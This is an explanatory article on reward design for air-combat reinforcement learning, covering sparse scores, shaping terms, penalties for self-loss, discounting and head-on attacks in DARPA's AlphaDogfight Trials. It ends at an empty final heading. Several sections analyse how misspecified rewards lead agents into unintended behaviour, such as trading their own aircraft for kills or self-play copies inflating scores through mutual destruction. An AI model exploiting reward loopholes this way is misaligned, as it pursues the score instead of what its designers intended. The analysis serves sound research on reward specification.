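# Reward functions for air-combat reinforcement learning: mutual destruction, shaping terms and pilot knowledge

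## How a simulated air fight becomes a learning problem

Air-combat reinforcement learning trains software agents to fight in simulated aircraft by trial and error. A reward function gives the agent a number after each step of the simulation, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to make the total as large as possible. The designer has to express everything they want from the agent through that number. If the reward leaves something out, the agent has no reason to do it, and some agents have behaved in ways that would be unacceptable from a human pilot.

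Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, put pilot training first among the uses for such agents, because current simulated opponents act predictably and instructors have to steer them by hand. Other uses are mission planning, the search for new tactics and unmanned combat aircraft.

The best-known test of the approach is the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition held in 2019 and 2020 by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Eight teams entered, and Heron Systems, a small company, won largely with head-on gun attacks. Its agent then beat an F-16 instructor pilot 5–0. The trials are a good starting point because the rules were simple and two of the groups involved have described them: the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the simulation, and Lockheed Martin, whose agent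 came second.

### One fight, step by step

In a fight between two simulated F-16s, the learning agent flies Blue and the opponent is Red. The simulation advances in small time steps. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which is a list of numbers giving Blue's position, velocity, attitude (how the aircraft is tilted and where it points) and remaining health, and much the same for Red. The agent responds with an action, which here means settings for the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. The simulator then moves both aircraft forward and returns a reward. An episode is one run from the opening positions to the end of the fight.

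Training takes a great many episodes. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Brett Darcey, then vice president of Heron Systems, said the winning agent had trained for the equivalent of 31 years of flight time.

The agent learns a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023) used neural networks as policies for Lockheed Martin's entry. Each network produced probabilities over control inputs instead of a single command, and the training method gave a small bonus for keeping those probabilities spread out. The bonus matters because an agent must try moves other than its best so far to find a better one.

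Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted total:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_0, r_1, r_2$ are the rewards at successive steps and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future. Because the discount applies per step, its effect over time depends on how long a step lasts. Pope and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, and their flying policies took 50 steps a second. A reward one second away therefore counts for about 61 percent of its nominal value, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1 percent. Their agent also had an upper layer, which chose among the flying policies ten times a second. With the same 0.99, a reward ten seconds away still counts for about 37 percent at that layer.

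### Who is pointing at whom

Pilots and programmers describe a dogfight with a few quantities. The track angle, which many papers call the antenna train angle, is the angle between Blue's nose and Red. It is zero when Blue points straight at Red. The adverse angle is the angle between Red's tail and Blue. It is zero when Blue is directly behind Red and 180 degrees when Blue is directly in front. The most important situations are those in which each angle is either zero or 180 degrees.

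| Blue's track angle | Blue's adverse angle | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | Blue is behind Red and aims at it |
| 0° | 180° | The two aircraft are nose to nose |
| 180° | 180° | Red is behind Blue and aims at it |
| 180° | 0° | The two aircraft are tail to tail |

Red's track angle is always 180 degrees minus Blue's adverse angle. Blue's track angle therefore measures the danger Blue poses to Red, while its adverse angle measures the danger Red poses to Blue. A reward that depends only on the track angle is the same in the first and second rows, although the first is the safest position in the fight and the second is among the most dangerous.

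Closure rate is the speed at which the distance between the aircraft shrinks. If Blue follows Red at equal speed, the closure rate is zero. If they fly straight at each other at 700 feet per second each, it is 1,400 feet per second, and they close a half-mile gap in about two seconds.

The weapons engagement zone is the region ahead of an aircraft in which its weapon does damage. The control zone lies behind the opponent. *AlphaDogfight Trials*, APL's account of the competition (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), describes it as the area from which a pilot can counter any defensive manoeuvre and stay in control. Pope and colleagues, drawing on a US Navy training manual, give its rough dimensions as a cone extending from the opponent's tail, 20 degrees wide at 2,000 feet and 40 degrees wide at 4,000. The Georgia Tech Research Institute learned from interviews with fighter pilots for its entry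 that getting behind the opponent and staying there was critical to winning (GTRI, 2020).

Last comes the hard deck, a minimum altitude that stands in for the ground. An aircraft that goes below it loses.

### Guns and missiles

All of this describes a fight within visual range, where pilots use guns and short-range missiles and a few degrees of nose position decide the outcome. Beyond visual range, pilots use long-range missiles and the important decisions are when to launch and how to evade, so the reward needs different terms. *BVR Sim* (2026), an open environment for such fights, keeps terms for geometry, altitude and speed but adds others for launching a missile, launching a needless second one, the missile's outcome and evading incoming missiles. It also has terms for survival and for winning or losing. The user sets a weight for each term and can switch a term off by setting its weight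 to zero.

Designers of close-range environments also disagree on weapons. *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026) equips a simulated F-16 with a gun, short-range missiles and countermeasures. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves out missiles because their range and guidance could defeat the purpose of a dogfight. Its cannon has a zone that reaches 3.5 kilometres and spans 8 degrees, and an aircraft inside it has an 80 percent chance of being destroyed at each step of a hundredth of a second. The AlphaDogfight Trials used only a gun, and a much weaker one. According to Johns Hopkins APL, teams in the programme that followed flew two against one and also had a missile for longer-range targets.

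### The rules of the AlphaDogfight environment

APL built its environment around JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator with a detailed model of the F-16. The simulator accepted control inputs 50 times a second, though a team could change them less often. Heron's agent changed them about ten times a second, and its developers credited this rate for its steady aim.

Unlike a real pilot, each agent had perfect state information. It knew its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, with no sensor noise, and could not lose sight of it.

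The gun had no trigger, and an aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a cone extending from its nose. In Aviation Week's *DARPA*, Benjamin Bell, who led the development of Heron's agent, explained that this spared the teams from training an agent when to fire, for which the data are "really sparse". The cone had an aperture of 2 degrees and was effective from 500 feet, where it was about 17 feet across, to 3,000 feet, where it was about 105 feet across. (Aviation Week gives the cone as 1 degree, which fits if the angle is measured from the centre line. Pope and colleagues' reward for aiming also switches on at a track angle of 1 degree.)

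Inside the cone, the damage per second depended on the distance $d$ in feet:

$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

The damage rate was zero outside the range limits. Suppose Blue follows Red at 2,000 feet and holds its aim, doing damage at a rate of 0.4 per second. If an undamaged aircraft has a health of 1, Red lasts two and a half seconds. It would last one and a quarter seconds at 1,000 feet and ten seconds at 2,750 feet. The damage rate rises as Blue gets closer, until damage stops abruptly inside 500 feet. Even at 500 feet, a kill takes a full second of steady aim, compared with a few hundredths of a second with the cannon in *Coordinated Strategies*. An approach that is reckless in one environment may be sensible in the other, so a result about aggression in one needs checking before it is applied to the other.

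A fight ended when gunfire or a descent below the 1,000-foot hard deck reduced either aircraft's health to zero. If this didn't happen within 300 seconds, the fight ended in a draw.

### What the native score counted

The environment came with a reward of its own. Pope and colleagues write it as

$$r_t = \mathbb{E}_{t' \in [0,T]}\left[\sum_{n=0}^{t} D_{wez}(t)\right], \quad T = 300$$

where $D_{wez}$ is the damage from the formula above. The notation is loose (the sum runs over $n$, but nothing inside it depends on $n$), and their description in words is clearer: the reward equals the average amount of total damage the agent has dealt to its opponent. DeMay and colleagues speak instead of a true score at the end of the game. On either account an agent that has never caught its opponent in the cone has earned nothing.

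This reward is sparse, meaning that it comes only at rare events. Suppose that Blue's nose points in a random direction. A cone that reaches 1 degree to either side of its centre line covers about one part in 13,000 of all directions, and a full-length fight has 15,000 steps. Even if Red stayed within range for the whole five minutes, random pointing would catch it for about one step per fight, and one step is worth at most 0.02 of damage. This estimate is crude and probably generous. Aircraft turn smoothly, so the hits would come in clusters, with long runs of fights that score exactly zero in between. An aircraft with random controls is also unlikely to stay above the hard deck for five minutes. Even the competitors' early agents, which had some training, repeatedly crashed into the ground, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*.

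Pope and colleagues say they did not train on the native score alone because an agent that never receives a reward has nothing to learn from. This problem is at least as great at long range. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) notes that earlier work trained agents for combat beyond visual range by rewarding only kills, but warns that relying on the final result often brings "extremely low exploration efficiency" and unstable training.

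DeMay and colleagues name two main remedies. One is reward shaping, in which the designer adds extra rewards or penalties, called shaping terms, to guide the agent towards situations in which it can score. These are usually given at every step. Darcey described Heron's shaping as very simple, based on the track angle and the distance to the target, with some other terms built on those. The other remedy is curriculum learning, in which the agent starts with an easy version of the task and moves to harder ones as it improves. APL trained its agents with a curriculum combined with self-play, in which an agent fights earlier copies of itself. DeMay and colleagues hold that a good curriculum can make shaping unnecessary, but many designers use both. *Temporal Action Representation Learning* gives a sparse reward for eliminating the opponent, adds dense shaping, and starts its curriculum with pure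 pursuit, without weapons.

Sparseness delays learning. The native score also had a flaw that more training could not fix, because it counted damage dealt but not damage received. If Red shot Blue down, the episode ended and Blue could earn no more, but Blue kept the reward it had already earned. Going below the hard deck also lost the fight without subtracting anything from the reward. An agent that lured its opponent below the hard deck won the fight but, under the formula as written, gained no reward for it. The competition ranked teams by fights won, which this reward did not measure.

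It is less clear how the simulator handled collisions. Pope and colleagues list gunfire and the hard deck as the ways to lose health, and neither they nor DeMay and colleagues mention a rule about aircraft that hit each other. This does not prove that the simulator ignored collisions, but other omissions suggest that it did. Air Force training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other and limit gunshots to angles of no more than 135 degrees, which excludes head-on attacks. According to Aviation Week, the simulation included neither limit, and Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, said both aircraft "were violating routinely". The Center for Public Integrity reported that Heron's agent sometimes veered away within 100 feet of a collision. It also gave a practical reason for the distance rule, which is that a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range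 may fly into the debris and lose an engine. Neither technical description mentions debris. The gun did no damage inside 500 feet, so the native score neither rewarded nor penalised Blue for being that close.

A designer who starts from such a score must add both the guidance that makes learning possible and an incentive for the agent to preserve its own aircraft.

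## Why a reward for destroying the enemy can favour mutual destruction

If a reward function gives credit for destroying the enemy but no penalty for losing the agent's own aircraft, training favours whichever tactic brings the most kills, however often that aircraft is lost. Adding a penalty changes this only if it is large enough, and the size needed depends on the tactics available to the agent.

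### What a tactic is worth

Let $K$ be the reward for destroying the enemy and $D$ the penalty for losing one's own aircraft. Leaving aside shaping terms and discounting for the moment, a tactic has the expected score

$$V = K \cdot P(\text{enemy destroyed}) - D \cdot P(\text{self destroyed})$$

Both aircraft can go down in the same fight, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose Blue can either fly straight at Red and shoot, or manoeuvre patiently for a position behind Red. The probabilities in this table are invented.

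| Outcome | Score | Head-on | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean kill | $K$ | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Mutual kill | $K - D$ | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Own loss | $-D$ | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The head-on tactic destroys Red in 80 percent of fights and costs Blue its aircraft in 60 percent. The patient tactic destroys Red in 55 percent and costs Blue its aircraft in 20 percent. The scores are therefore $0.8K - 0.6D$ and $0.55K - 0.2D$, and the head-on tactic scores higher when

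$$0.25K > 0.4D, \quad \text{that is,} \quad D < 0.625K$$

| Penalty for own loss | Head-on score | Patient score |
|---|---|---|
| $D = 0$ | $0.80K$ | $0.55K$ |
| $D = K$ | $0.20K$ | $0.35K$ |
| $D = 2K$ | $-0.40K$ | $0.15K$ |

With no penalty for losing its own aircraft, an agent earns exactly as much for a mutual kill as for a clean one. The head-on tactic scores much higher because it produces ten times as many mutual kills, even though it produces fewer clean ones. This is a kamikaze incentive: the agent scores better by destroying the enemy and losing its own aircraft than by taking a safer course.

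The agent can favour mutual destruction even when its own death reduces its reward. At $D = 0.5K$, a clean kill is worth twice as much as a mutual one, and Blue would still do best to shoot Red down and survive. The head-on tactic nevertheless earns more reward overall, because the reward from its extra kills exceeds the penalty from its extra losses. This incentive comes from the basic objective, not from shaped rewards, which DeMay and colleagues warn often encourage behaviour against the spirit of the game.

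The break-even value of 0.625 is the number of extra kills divided by the number of extra losses (0.25 over 0.40), so it changes with the opponent and with the agent's skill. Suppose Red is very good at keeping others off its tail, and with the patient tactic Blue destroys Red in only 20 percent of fights and loses its own aircraft in 40 percent. The head-on tactic now scores higher for any $D$ below $3K$. An unskilled agent is in a similar position against any opponent, because it has not yet learned to get behind an aircraft and stay there. A penalty that suits a skilled agent may therefore fail to steer an unskilled one away from head-on attacks, and an agent that settles on those early gets little practice at anything else.

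Changing the penalty for a loss can reverse the ranking of two versions of an agent, as evaluation results for Lockheed Martin's agent show. Pope and colleagues tested each version in 300 simulated fights, 100 against each of three opponents. The first version won 157 and lost 105, while the third won 136 and lost 73. The first ranks higher by wins alone, but the third leads by 63 to 52 on wins minus losses, the measure the team used to choose its competition entry. If a win adds $K$ to the score and a loss subtracts $D$, the two versions tie at about $D = 0.66K$, and the third ranks higher when $D$ is larger. The counts don't list mutual kills separately, so they can't be used to tell whether either version traded its own aircraft for the opponent's.

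### How designers set the two numbers

Near the break-even point, a small change in the reward can produce a large change in behaviour. In the example, the head-on tactic scores $0.44K$ and the other tactic $0.43K$ at $D = 0.60K$, but raising $D$ to $0.65K$ changes the scores to $0.41K$ and $0.42K$. An agent that always picks the higher-scoring tactic would then lose its aircraft in 20 percent of fights instead of 60 percent.

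This may explain why Lu and Chen (2025), in *Empowering Aerial Maneuver Games Through Model-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a preprint on close-range fights, call hand-tuning the kill reward against the crash penalty "brittle". They say that small changes in the relative scale can make the agent reckless or keep it from engaging, and give this as a reason for using a different method. Their experiments vary a limit on crashes instead of the two rewards, so the claim is better read as a report from practice than as a measured result.

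Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, chose their reward values with this problem in mind. They simulate two-dimensional fights between teams of aircraft. When training the policy that does the fighting, they give the agent between 1 and 2 for a kill, with more for a kill from behind, and subtract 2 when it is shot down and 5 when it leaves the permitted area. They explain that a failure should weigh more than a kill, and that a positive total from kills and failure penalties would be counterproductive.

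In a single exchange, the rewards discourage mutual destruction as intended. A mutual kill scores between −1 and 0, and a head-on one should fall towards the lower end because it doesn't earn the bonus for attacking from behind. But an agent that destroys two opponents before it is shot down earns 2 to 4 points and loses 2, for a net score between 0 and 2. The 5-point penalty is large enough to outweigh two kills, and the authors give that case as their reason for it, but it applies only to leaving the area. In a fight between teams, the 2-point penalty for being shot down may therefore not deter an agent from sacrificing itself to destroy two opponents.

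Some environments leave the decision to the user. In *BVR Sim*, a user who switches off the survival term may remove most of $D$ without changing $K$. The environment can also output each reward term separately, so the user can check whether an agent's high score comes from fights it survives.

A low $D$ can be appropriate. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* lists low cost and no risk to personnel as advantages of uncrewed combat aircraft. An air force might willingly lose one cheap drone to destroy a crewed fighter, and a reward with $D$ well below $K$ would then match its preferences. The same reward would be wrong for an agent that simulates a human opponent in pilot training, because trainees would learn to fight an enemy who doesn't mind dying. It is a mistake to leave $D$ at zero without considering how the agent will be used.

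### A head-on pass under the AlphaDogfight rules

The invented probabilities assumed that a head-on attack often destroys both aircraft. Under the damage formula of the AlphaDogfight Trials this can be checked. Suppose Blue and Red fly straight at each other at a closure rate of $v$ feet per second, and each holds its aim from 3,000 feet, where the gun starts to do damage, down to 500 feet, where it stops. Each aircraft then takes total damage of

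$$\frac{1}{v}\int_{500}^{3000} \frac{3000 - x}{2500}\,dx = \frac{1250}{v}$$

The damage rate climbs steadily from 0 to 1 per second, so it averages one half per second over a pass that lasts $2500/v$ seconds.

At a closing speed of 1,500 feet per second, the pass takes 1.7 seconds and each aircraft takes 0.83 of damage. If full health is 1, both have about 17 percent left, and another fifth of a second in the opponent's sights at 1,000 feet would destroy either one. They also have only a third of a second to avoid a collision after reaching 500 feet. At a closing speed of 1,250 feet per second, or about 370 knots for each aircraft, both reach zero health just as the gun cuts out. At lower speeds, both are destroyed before that point.

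The last 1,000 feet of the approach before the cut-off account for 64 percent of the damage, and the first 1,000 feet for 16 percent. If Blue breaks off at 1,500 feet, it gives up nearly two thirds of the damage it could have done, and it may be no safer, because Red can follow the turn and keep shooting. The environment's native score counted only damage dealt, so breaking off has no benefit under it. Holding course through the pass at 1,500 feet per second earns each aircraft 0.83, with no penalty for the damage it takes.

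The result is symmetrical only if both sides aim equally well. Suppose they close at 1,200 feet per second, with Blue on target from 3,000 feet and Red only from 2,000. Blue destroys Red at about 550 feet, by which point Blue has lost 0.83 of its own health, though the result alone would look like a clean kill. If Red had been on target 1,000 feet earlier, which is less than a second at that speed, both would have been destroyed. A head-on attack can therefore be an excellent tactic for the side that aims better and a gamble when the two are equal. The native score rewarded the damage in both cases.

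Pope and colleagues define a win as the opponent's health reaching zero. Taken literally, this would make both pilots winners of a mutual kill.

The assumption that full health is 1 may be wrong. Pope and colleagues observed that fights sometimes ended a single step after an aircraft first got its opponent in the cone. At the formula's highest rate, an aircraft does 0.02 of damage in one step of a fiftieth of a second, too little to destroy an undamaged opponent with a health of 1. Those opponents may already have been damaged, full health may have been lower than 1, or the simulator may have applied the formula differently. If full health was lower, a head-on pass was deadlier than calculated here.

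Pope and colleagues wanted to avoid such short fights, which gave their two shooting policies too little practice inside the cone, so they gave both aircraft ten times the health while training these policies. On the same assumptions, each aircraft would then lose about 8 percent of its health in the pass at 1,500 feet per second. A policy trained this way gets a lot of practice at head-on shooting but is rarely destroyed in a single pass. The reward penalised these policies for being in the opponent's sights, and this penalty had to supply the deterrent that a quick death would otherwise have provided.

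### Scoring a mutual kill as a draw

An obvious correction is to score the fight like a game, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a mutual kill. This sets $D$ equal to $K$, which makes the patient tactic the better one in the invented example. Selmonaj and colleagues use these values for kills and losses in their upper-level policy, which selects whether each aircraft fights or escapes.

Zero-sum scoring, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, also removes a problem in self-play. In a mutual kill each side scores $K - D$. If $K$ is larger than $D$, two copies of the same agent can both raise their scores by destroying each other, and anyone watching only the average reward would see steady improvement. Zero-sum scoring sets $K = D$, so neither copy gains from a mutual kill.

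Under zero-sum scoring, a mutual kill can still be attractive to a side that is losing. Suppose Red is behind Blue, and take another set of invented numbers. If Blue keeps evading, it has an 80 percent chance of being shot down, a 10 percent chance of a clean kill and a 10 percent chance that both survive, for an expected score of −0.7. If Blue turns back towards Red, it has a 50 percent chance of a mutual kill, a 40 percent chance of being shot down alone and a 10 percent chance of a clean kill, for an expected score of −0.3. Turning back raises Blue's expected score even though Blue is destroyed in 90 percent of fights instead of 80.

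A larger penalty $D$ can deter some mutual kills, but not all. In this example, turning back is worthwhile for any $D$ below $5K$. But if Blue is certain to die whatever it does, it scores $-D$ if it dies alone and $K - D$ if it also destroys its enemy. The penalty is the same in both cases, so no value of $D$ will stop a doomed agent from taking its enemy with it. To remove that incentive, the designer would have to withhold $K$ whenever the agent also dies, so that a mutual kill scores the same as a loss.

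Whether that is an improvement depends on what the agent is for. An air force that is going to lose an aircraft anyway would usually like the enemy to lose one as well, so a reward that encourages this is appropriate. For a training opponent it seems a bad idea, for the same reason as before. The incentive is reversed for the side that is ahead. An agent with an expected score of 0.5 would do worse by accepting a mutual kill, which scores 0, so it has good reason to keep clear of a desperate opponent.

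Some reward functions address collisions specifically. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) gives its final reward only if a missile brings the opponent down, and nothing if the agent rams it. The reward for a missile kill doesn't depend on the agent's own survival, however, so this rule doesn't address the case where two aircraft shoot each other down. *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat* (2023) goes further and gives the agent −1 when the two aircraft come within 10 metres of each other. This is as bad as the worst position the reward recognises, with the opponent behind the agent and pointing straight at it. But the agent can receive nearly −1 at every step it spends in that position, so if a collision ends the episode, colliding may bring a smaller total penalty.

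Zero-sum scoring also gives mutual kills and stalemates the same score, 0. Lu and Chen found that stalemates hinder training, because once both agents have learned to evade, fights often end without a result and the agents learn little from them. If a designer responded by adding a small penalty for fights that run out of time, but not for mutual kills, an agent would score higher by dying together with its opponent than by letting time run out.

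In team fights, the score may apply to the whole team. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives +1,000 for victory, −1,000 for defeat and 0 for anything else, all at the end of the episode. After weighting, victory contributes 300 points. The reward has no separate penalty for losing one aircraft. It does penalise the agent while a missile is approaching, but by at most 0.3 points per step. Suppose two aircraft are fighting one, and victory means the enemy has none left. If one of the two is lost while destroying the last enemy, the team still gets the full reward for victory. Zero-sum scoring between teams can therefore strongly reward the side with greater numbers for mutual destruction between individual aircraft.

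### When the loss comes too late to count

Discounting gives later outcomes less weight, an effect that the analysis so far leaves out. With the settings that Pope and colleagues used for their flying policies, a loss ten seconds away counts for about 0.7 percent of its full value ($0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$).

A dive might let Blue take a tenth of Red's health now but leave Blue where Red will shoot it down ten seconds later. If the reward is proportional to damage, the shot earns $0.1K$. With $D = K$, the penalty for being shot down is discounted to only $0.0066K$, so the dive increases Blue's discounted return. The penalty would have to be about 15 times the reward for a kill to offset the reward for the shot. The agent may choose the dive even if it correctly predicts being shot down, because this discount factor makes a penalty ten seconds away very small.

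Discounting can't explain a mutual kill within a single head-on pass, because both aircraft go down at almost the same moment and $K$ and $D$ shrink equally. But it does affect the comparison between a quick attack and a slow one. Suppose the head-on tactic from the first example takes 3 seconds and the patient one takes 30, with all rewards and penalties arriving at the end.

| Discount factor and steps per second | Weight after 3 seconds | Weight after 30 seconds | Head-on scores higher when |
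|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 1 | 1 | $D < 0.625K$ |
| 0.998, 5 steps | 0.97 | 0.74 | $D < 0.85K$ |
| 0.99, 10 steps | 0.74 | 0.05 | $D < 1.30K$ |
| 0.99, 50 steps | 0.22 | 0.0000003 | $D < 1.33K$ |

The row with 5 steps uses the settings of Lu and Chen. The next-to-last row uses Pope and colleagues' settings for the upper layer, which chose among their flying policies, and the last row uses their settings for those policies. In the last row, the patient tactic has a value close to zero at the start of the fight, so the agent will attack head-on as long as attacking has a positive value. This is the case up to $D = 1.33K$. Setting $D$ equal to $K$ was enough to make the patient tactic better when outcomes counted in full, but it is not enough with these settings.

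The discount factor and the number of steps per second therefore affect how much weight the agent gives its own survival, even if the designer chose them for other reasons.

The table exaggerates the effect for a real agent because it leaves out shaping terms, which can reward Blue at every step for getting into a better position, long before the kill. Pope and colleagues also penalised their policies as soon as Red got them in its sights, so the penalty came well before the loss itself. They don't attribute any of their agent's behaviour to the discount factor, and the argument here is based on arithmetic, not on an experiment that varied the discount factor.

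### Three kinds of recklessness

When an agent flies at its opponent and dies, the behaviour can have different causes that need different remedies, though people who watch it tend to call it reckless.

The agent may be making a trade, in which a mutual kill scores better than what it expects from continuing the fight, either because $K$ is larger than $D$ or because it is about to lose anyway. Or it may be accepting a risk. It would score more by surviving, but flying safely would mean giving up too many kills, or the danger is too far in the future to carry much weight. In both cases the agent has learned its reward function correctly, and any fault is in the chosen values, such as $K$ and $D$.

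The remaining possibility is that the agent fails to predict the loss. Lu and Chen trained an agent with DreamerV3, a general-purpose algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains partly on episodes generated by that model. The unmodified agent learned basic evasion, but it sometimes seemed insensitive to imminent threats and cruised "idly into danger". They suspected that the learned model predicted critical moments badly, which led the agent to overestimate its chances in dangerous situations.

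They then compared the returns the agent imagined with the rewards it actually received. As training went on, the model's own measure of error fell, but the agent overestimated its performance by more. This fits their explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the comparison covers performance as a whole, not specifically the moments before a loss. They also added a training objective that makes the model more sensitive to events near the end of an episode, and the agent won fewer fights when they removed it. That result also doesn't show whether the agent blundered into threats more often.

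A designer can tell the causes apart by changing one thing at a time. If the agent is trading, scoring a mutual kill as a loss should make it stop. If it is accepting a risk, a higher $D$ or a longer horizon should make it more careful. If it doesn't foresee the loss, a higher $D$ may do very little, because a penalty has little effect when the agent gives it almost no chance of happening. The designer can also compare the agent's estimate of its future reward a few seconds before it dies with the reward it then receives. On average, the estimate should be roughly right if the agent is trading or accepting a risk, and too high if it fails to foresee its losses. If the designer keeps raising $D$ without this check, the crashes may stop only because the agent has given up fighting.

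## Head-on attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials

The final event of the trials ran from 18 to 20 August 2020. The eight teams' agents first fought agents written by APL, then each other, and the best four advanced to a knockout round on the last day. Each knockout match consisted of 20 fights in which neither aircraft started with an advantage. According to DeMay and colleagues, Heron Systems beat Aurora 17–2 in one semi-final, Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13–2 in the other, and Heron won the final 16–4.

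Heron's agent relied on one attack. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the agent immediately turned towards its opponent, flew straight at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment. DARPA's commentators called the agent "hyperaggressive" and said it had superhuman aim.

### The last 300 feet

Lockheed Martin's agent also attacked head-on, so fights in the final tended to open with both aircraft shooting at each other. Pope and colleagues report that their agent usually didn't survive this first exchange, and that Heron's agent had little health left afterward. When Lockheed's agent did survive, it could generally gain a better position and keep it.

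The two teams explain the result differently. Heron's Benjamin Bell told Aviation Week that both aircraft were doing damage nose to nose, but that Lockheed's agent kept losing its aim for fractions of a second while Heron's went on scoring. Pope and colleagues found that their agent had scored 7 percent more shots than Heron's, but from farther away and with less damage per shot on average. Both accounts may be right. The 7 percent covers the whole match, including any shots Lockheed's agent scored in long fights after surviving the first pass. Heron's aim could still have been better in the short exchanges that decided most of the fights.

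Pope and colleagues also noticed that their Lockheed agent seemed to stop attacking inside 800 feet and start positioning itself for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking. Under the damage formula, the stretch from 800 feet down to the gun's 500-foot cut-off accounts for 23 percent of the damage in a full head-on pass, but only 12 percent of the distance. Suppose the two aircraft close at 1,250 feet per second, both start with a health of 1, and both aim perfectly until they are 800 feet apart. If only Heron's agent keeps its aim after that, Lockheed's aircraft reaches zero health just as the gun cuts out, and Heron's survives with 23 percent. Pope and colleagues describe a similar pattern.

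They suspect that the early break-off came from training with ten times the normal health. They also hadn't given the agent its opponent's health as an input, so it couldn't tell when one more hit would win.

Their published reward function may be another cause. The agent's reward for having the opponent in its sights is multiplied by a factor that falls to one half at 1,000 feet and to about 2 percent at 800 feet. The penalty for being in the opponent's sights stays close to full strength down to 500 feet. An agent trained on these two terms has an incentive to break off at about the distance where Lockheed's did. The simulator's damage formula gave the opposite incentive.

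### Five fights against a pilot

Heron's agent then fought a pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. He flew in a virtual-reality headset that showed an icon for the opponent's position and a red flash whenever the opponent had him in its sights. The five fights started from neutral positions at different altitudes.

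The agent won all five fights, mostly with quick kills at the merge, when the two aircraft first meet. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Banger never got off a shot. He had watched the earlier matches and tried to evade the opening attack, but he got through the early merges only in the last fight. There he used aggressive out-of-plane manoeuvring, which means leaving the plane in which the opponent is turning. This makes the attacker re-aim, and at 2,000 feet the gun's cone was only about 70 feet across.

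Banger also took that fight down towards the hard deck. Bell thought Banger was trying to exploit a known weakness of Heron's agents, which had previously gone below the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations. Heron had worked on this before the final, and its agent stayed above the hard deck and won.

DeMay and colleagues conclude from the trials that agents could surpass human experts. Five wins against one pilot are weak evidence for this, since an agent with a true win rate of 55 percent would win five fights in a row about one time in twenty. The speed of the kills suggests a larger advantage, but only under the rules of this simulator, where the agent always knew Banger's exact position and Banger had to look for the agent.

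Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0, taking shots from head-on and from the side and exploiting the pilot's positional mistakes. It tended to turn away at 800 feet, while Heron's agent kept going, yet it did just as well against a human pilot. Breaking off later helped Heron's agent against another agent that shot head-on, but there is no sign that it needed to do so to beat a person.

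### How often Heron's agent was shot down

The Center for Public Integrity counted 213 kills and 16 losses for Heron's agent against other computers. If a mutual kill counted as a loss, at most 16 of the 213 kills were mutual, or about one in 13. In the final, the agent's 16 kills and 4 losses add up to exactly 20, the number of fights, so a mutual kill was possible only if another fight ended without a kill. By the competition's count, Heron's agent did not win by trading its aircraft for the opponent's.

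The count makes the tactic look better than it is, however. Because a fight ended as soon as either aircraft reached zero health, a mutual kill required both to reach zero in the same fiftieth of a second. If Heron's aircraft had 5 percent of its health left when the opponent went down, the fight counted as a clean win. Two real aircraft exchanging fire at that range could easily destroy each other with shells already in the air, so a narrow win in the simulator might be a mutual kill in reality.

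The count doesn't include near-collisions. According to the Center's news report, Heron's agent sometimes came within 100 feet of hitting its opponent, but the report doesn't give the number of such passes or explain how the distance was measured. Pope and colleagues' test results have no entry for collisions either. None of these accounts gives a rate of suicidal attacks. Rules against ramming, such as those in some later reward functions, aren't evidence of how often agents ram.

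### What pilots may do in training

Air Force pilots train under much stricter limits. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020), dated six weeks before the final and in force at the time, sets a minimum separation of 500 feet, which rises to 1,000 feet at night or in bad weather. When two aircraft approach head-on, each pilot clears to the right unless that would make their paths cross. The pilot whose nose is higher also tries to pass above the other if their aircraft has enough energy.

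The 135-degree limit on gun attacks is measured in aspect and applies inside 9,000 feet. Aspect usually means the adverse angle, so the rule excludes attacks from within 45 degrees of the target's nose. The simulated gun reached only 3,000 feet, so every shot in a head-on attack in the trials broke the rule. At a closing speed of 1,500 feet per second, a pilot in training would have had to break off six seconds before the aircraft met, which is four seconds before the simulated gun came into range.

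Banger's manoeuvres in his best fight would probably have broken the rules too. Pilots may not perform rolling or exaggerated vertical manoeuvres below 5,000 feet above the ground, and he was fighting out of plane while descending towards a hard deck at 1,000 feet.

These are safety rules for training, and commanders can apply for waivers. As Aviation Week pointed out, such limits wouldn't apply in real combat. That a tactic is forbidden in training doesn't mean it would be a bad one in war. The Air Force didn't relax the limits after the trials. The next edition of its rules, *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022), has the same 500-foot separation, instruction to clear to the right and limit on gun attacks.

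### Reckless, or right for the game?

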